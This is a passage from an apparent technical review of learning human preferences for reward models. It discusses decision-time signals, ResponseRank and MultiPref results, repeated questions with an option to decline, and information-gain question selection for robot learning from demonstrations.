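The proof depends on the network having to apply the same linear formula to everyone, though the paper presents the result as a limit of binary choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model the paper assumes, logistic regression would recover a person's reward weights from enough of their choices. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives a quantity proportional to the difference in reward, which allows the network's linear formula to work for everyone.

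The table shows how often GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted choices correctly in the experiments. People labeled "familiar" resemble those in the training data.

| Test | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar people | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, new people | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar people, 16 examples | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, new people, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
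| Food choices, new people, 8 examples | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Food choices, new people, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food data come from 42 real participants, who chose between pairs of foods and received one item from the chosen pair at random. This makes the gain for new people better evidence that decision times carry useful information than any simulation would be. But only a few participants were treated as new people, and the score measures predictions rather than whether the inferred preferences were right. The choices were also between snacks, which people can take in quickly.

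Sun and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5 for everyone and treat any difference from that as part of the reward. A hasty person then appears to have stronger preferences than a careful one. This would distort a compromise between the two people, though it doesn't change which option the learner expects each of them to prefer.

### Comparing annotators only with themselves

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating thresholds. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order, with larger reward differences for faster choices. It also requires the chosen option to have the higher reward in every comparison. Because the method never compares response times between annotators, someone who is always quick doesn't appear to have strong preferences about everything.

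This method assumes much less than the drift-diffusion model does. It only assumes that faster answers indicate stronger preferences within each group of comparisons, whatever the exact relationship. If annotators tire and start to rush, the designer can also group the comparisons by working session. An annotator who makes only one comparison provides no information about preference strength, and the method then reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

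The researchers simulated annotators of different speeds and generated their choices and response times in three ways, including with the drift-diffusion model. Their method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to be as accurate and to capture the strength of preferences as well. Shuffling the response times made the method perform worse, so at least part of the gain came from the times themselves.

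The researchers then tried ranking by decision time on real judgements of language-model answers. They used the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, with four judgements per pair and a recorded time for each judgement. The method performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that decision times were not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset. They suggest that the annotation process may be the reason. Workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several separate qualities and write a justification, and the recorded time may include all of this.

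Other signals of preference strength did better. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose by 3.0 percentage points. This approach also matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer comparisons. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

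Agreement among annotators can also mislead. If four hurried annotators all miss the same false claim, they agree perfectly, and the reward model would then learn a strong preference for the false answer.

### Reading, interruptions and careless clicks

Someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading them. The drift-diffusion model covers only the decision that follows, so researchers add a separate term for reading time, which psychologists call non-decision time. Leaving it out can make the estimated threshold far too high. We calculate that in Echenique and colleagues' method, with 5,000 answers, ignoring a constant delay of half a time unit would add about 5 to the estimate. The true threshold in their simulations was 1.25.

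Sawarni and colleagues derive a correction for a delay that is the same for every answer, and leave delays that vary between people or texts to future work. They treat the delay as known, but prove that their method is only slightly sensitive to a small error in the assumed delay. Treating it as known is more plausible for images than for text because, as they acknowledge, reading time may depend on what people read.

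For long answers, Echenique and colleagues instead suggest treating the difficulty of reading as one of the features that determine v. This could make a trait part of the learned goal. A feature that changes v also changes the model's prediction of which answer people will choose, so the learner could mistake slow reading for a preference for short answers.

Interruptions make a person look undecided. If an annotator takes a phone call halfway through an easy comparison, a learner that relies on average response times will infer a weak preference. The weighted average does better because it gives very slow answers almost no weight, so it loses only the information from that answer.

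Careless clicks distort the weighted average more. With a threshold of 1, an answer after 0.1 time units gets a weight of 9. As our own illustration, if 5% of all answers are clicks on the first option made that fast, they add 0.45 to the estimated average preference for it. The average preference in the paper's simulations is only 0.25. Showing the two options in random order would make these clicks cancel out on average, unless careless annotators favor some feature of the answer itself, such as its length.

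Decision times also can't reveal a fault that the annotator didn't notice. Someone who skims an answer with an invented citation may prefer it quickly and confidently. The model then infers a strong preference, even though a few more minutes of checking would have reversed it.

Most developers couldn't use these methods yet. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't include decision times, and argue that recording them would take little effort. MultiPref suggests that a single time for the whole task isn't enough. Annotation software would at least have to record when the annotator made the choice, separately from the other questions, and preferably also when they finished reading.

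### Asking twice and allowing ties

Even without timing its annotators, a company can learn more from them by changing what it asks. Saravanan and colleagues describe the answers to a question with three numbers, counting a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1. The average answer is μ. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in the average answer each would give if asked many times. The share of responses in which the person would rather not pick either option is α. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who are forced to choose in these cases pick x or y with equal probability.

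The previous section described how an even split (μ = 0) can hide either indifference or firm disagreement. If nobody prefers either option, α = 1 and τ = 0. If half of the people would always choose x and half would always choose y, τ = 1 and α = 0. Both are zero if everyone's answer changes at random from one moment to the next. More generally, the same forced choices fit every combination that satisfies

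$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

Many people may have no preference even when a large majority chooses x. If 80% of people choose x, then μ = 0.6, and as many as 40% may have had no preference, with half of them choosing x by chance.

A second answer from each person reveals lasting differences between annotators, measured here by τ, as it did for the consistent and hurried annotators in an earlier section. The rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with themselves, is exactly τ/2. In a hypothetical example, half of the annotators choose x 95% of the time and the other half choose it 5% of the time. Two annotators picked at random then disagree 50% of the time, while a single annotator gives two different answers 9.5% of the time. The difference is 40.5 percentage points, so τ is 0.81. Allowing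 people to decline reveals α directly, as the share who do. A developer who wants to know both τ and α therefore needs to collect second answers and allow people to decline.

Saravanan and colleagues recommend a different response to each situation. If many people decline to choose, the system should ask for more information or abstain. If the disagreement lasts, it should personalise its answers, and if the disagreement is momentary, it should average out the noise. They tested this rule on simulated questions of all three kinds that produced identical forced choices. With forced choices alone, the rule did little better than guessing. When only repeated questions were added, it could not recognise hidden ties, and when only the option to decline was added, it could not tell momentary noise from lasting disagreement. The rule reliably found the right response only when both were added.

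These simulations used at most 64 repeated questions and 64 questions with an option to decline, plus 512 forced choices, for each item. By our calculation, the paper's guarantee for one question, with the same settings and 95% confidence, requires about 9,000 people to answer twice and about 36,000 more to answer once. Such guarantees usually overstate how much data is needed, but even MultiPref has only four judgements of each pair. Developers would have to combine many similar questions, and the result would depend on which questions they considered similar.

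Repeating a question also doesn't show whether a lasting disagreement comes from people's goals or their traits. Someone who skims every answer will miss the same fault both times, so the rule would personalise to an answer it should treat as a mistake. Saravanan and colleagues avoid claiming that all lasting disagreement reflects people's values. Recording decision times for repeated questions would help, because researchers can estimate a person's threshold from several timed answers. The option to decline has a similar problem if hurried annotators use it to finish sooner.

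### Choosing the next question

A learner can also choose its questions. The usual rule is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{goal and traits})\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the learner doesn't know what the person will answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew everything about the person. The best questions are therefore ones where the competing explanations make confident but conflicting predictions.

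This rule would separate the hurried and unhurried cup carriers, whose route choices were identical. Asking either of them about another detour under the same conditions would yield zero bits. Suppose, as our own illustration, that the learner instead asks whether a robot should take a 6-second detour on a quiet afternoon. The hurried person, who assigns a spill a penalty of 200, says yes with probability 0.88. The unhurried person, with a penalty of 100 and steadier choices, says yes with probability 0.02. If the learner considers the two explanations equally likely, this would yield an expected 0.66 bits. The question works only if the person can imagine having time to spare, and someone on the way to a train may still answer as if in a hurry.

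Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this rule to make up for a demonstrator's limited attention. A person showing a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may reliably avoid the hot stove but forget to keep the knife away from other people. An ordinary learner could conclude that the demonstrator doesn't mind the knife passing close to someone.

The robot in this study first sorts the features of the task into three groups. It uses an earlier method to identify which features the person taught well and which they taught poorly, based on how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It uses a language model to identify features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no effect on the reward, and discards its conclusions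 about the poorly taught ones. Its remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the poorly taught features, so the information-gain rule selects questions about them.

This is a sensible way to handle the ambiguity between inattention and indifference. When demonstrations are inconsistent about how far to stay from people, the robot can ask before deciding what the inconsistency means. Relying on the language model's judgement is riskier, because if the model wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, the robot starts out nearly certain that the person doesn't care about that feature.

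The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those. In simulations with a robot arm, starting from the corrected beliefs gave results up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study by Merker and colleagues, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and each made the other more effective.

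However, the explanations bring back an old problem. The model assumes that people who follow the instruction ignore every other feature. If the only uncertain feature is the robot's distance from a person, their answers show whether they prefer the robot to keep further away, but they never weigh that distance against anything else. The robot can judge how much distance matters only from how consistently they choose, which requires assuming a value of beta. Asking people to trade distance against time would measure the importance of distance more directly, but they would have to pay attention to two things at once.
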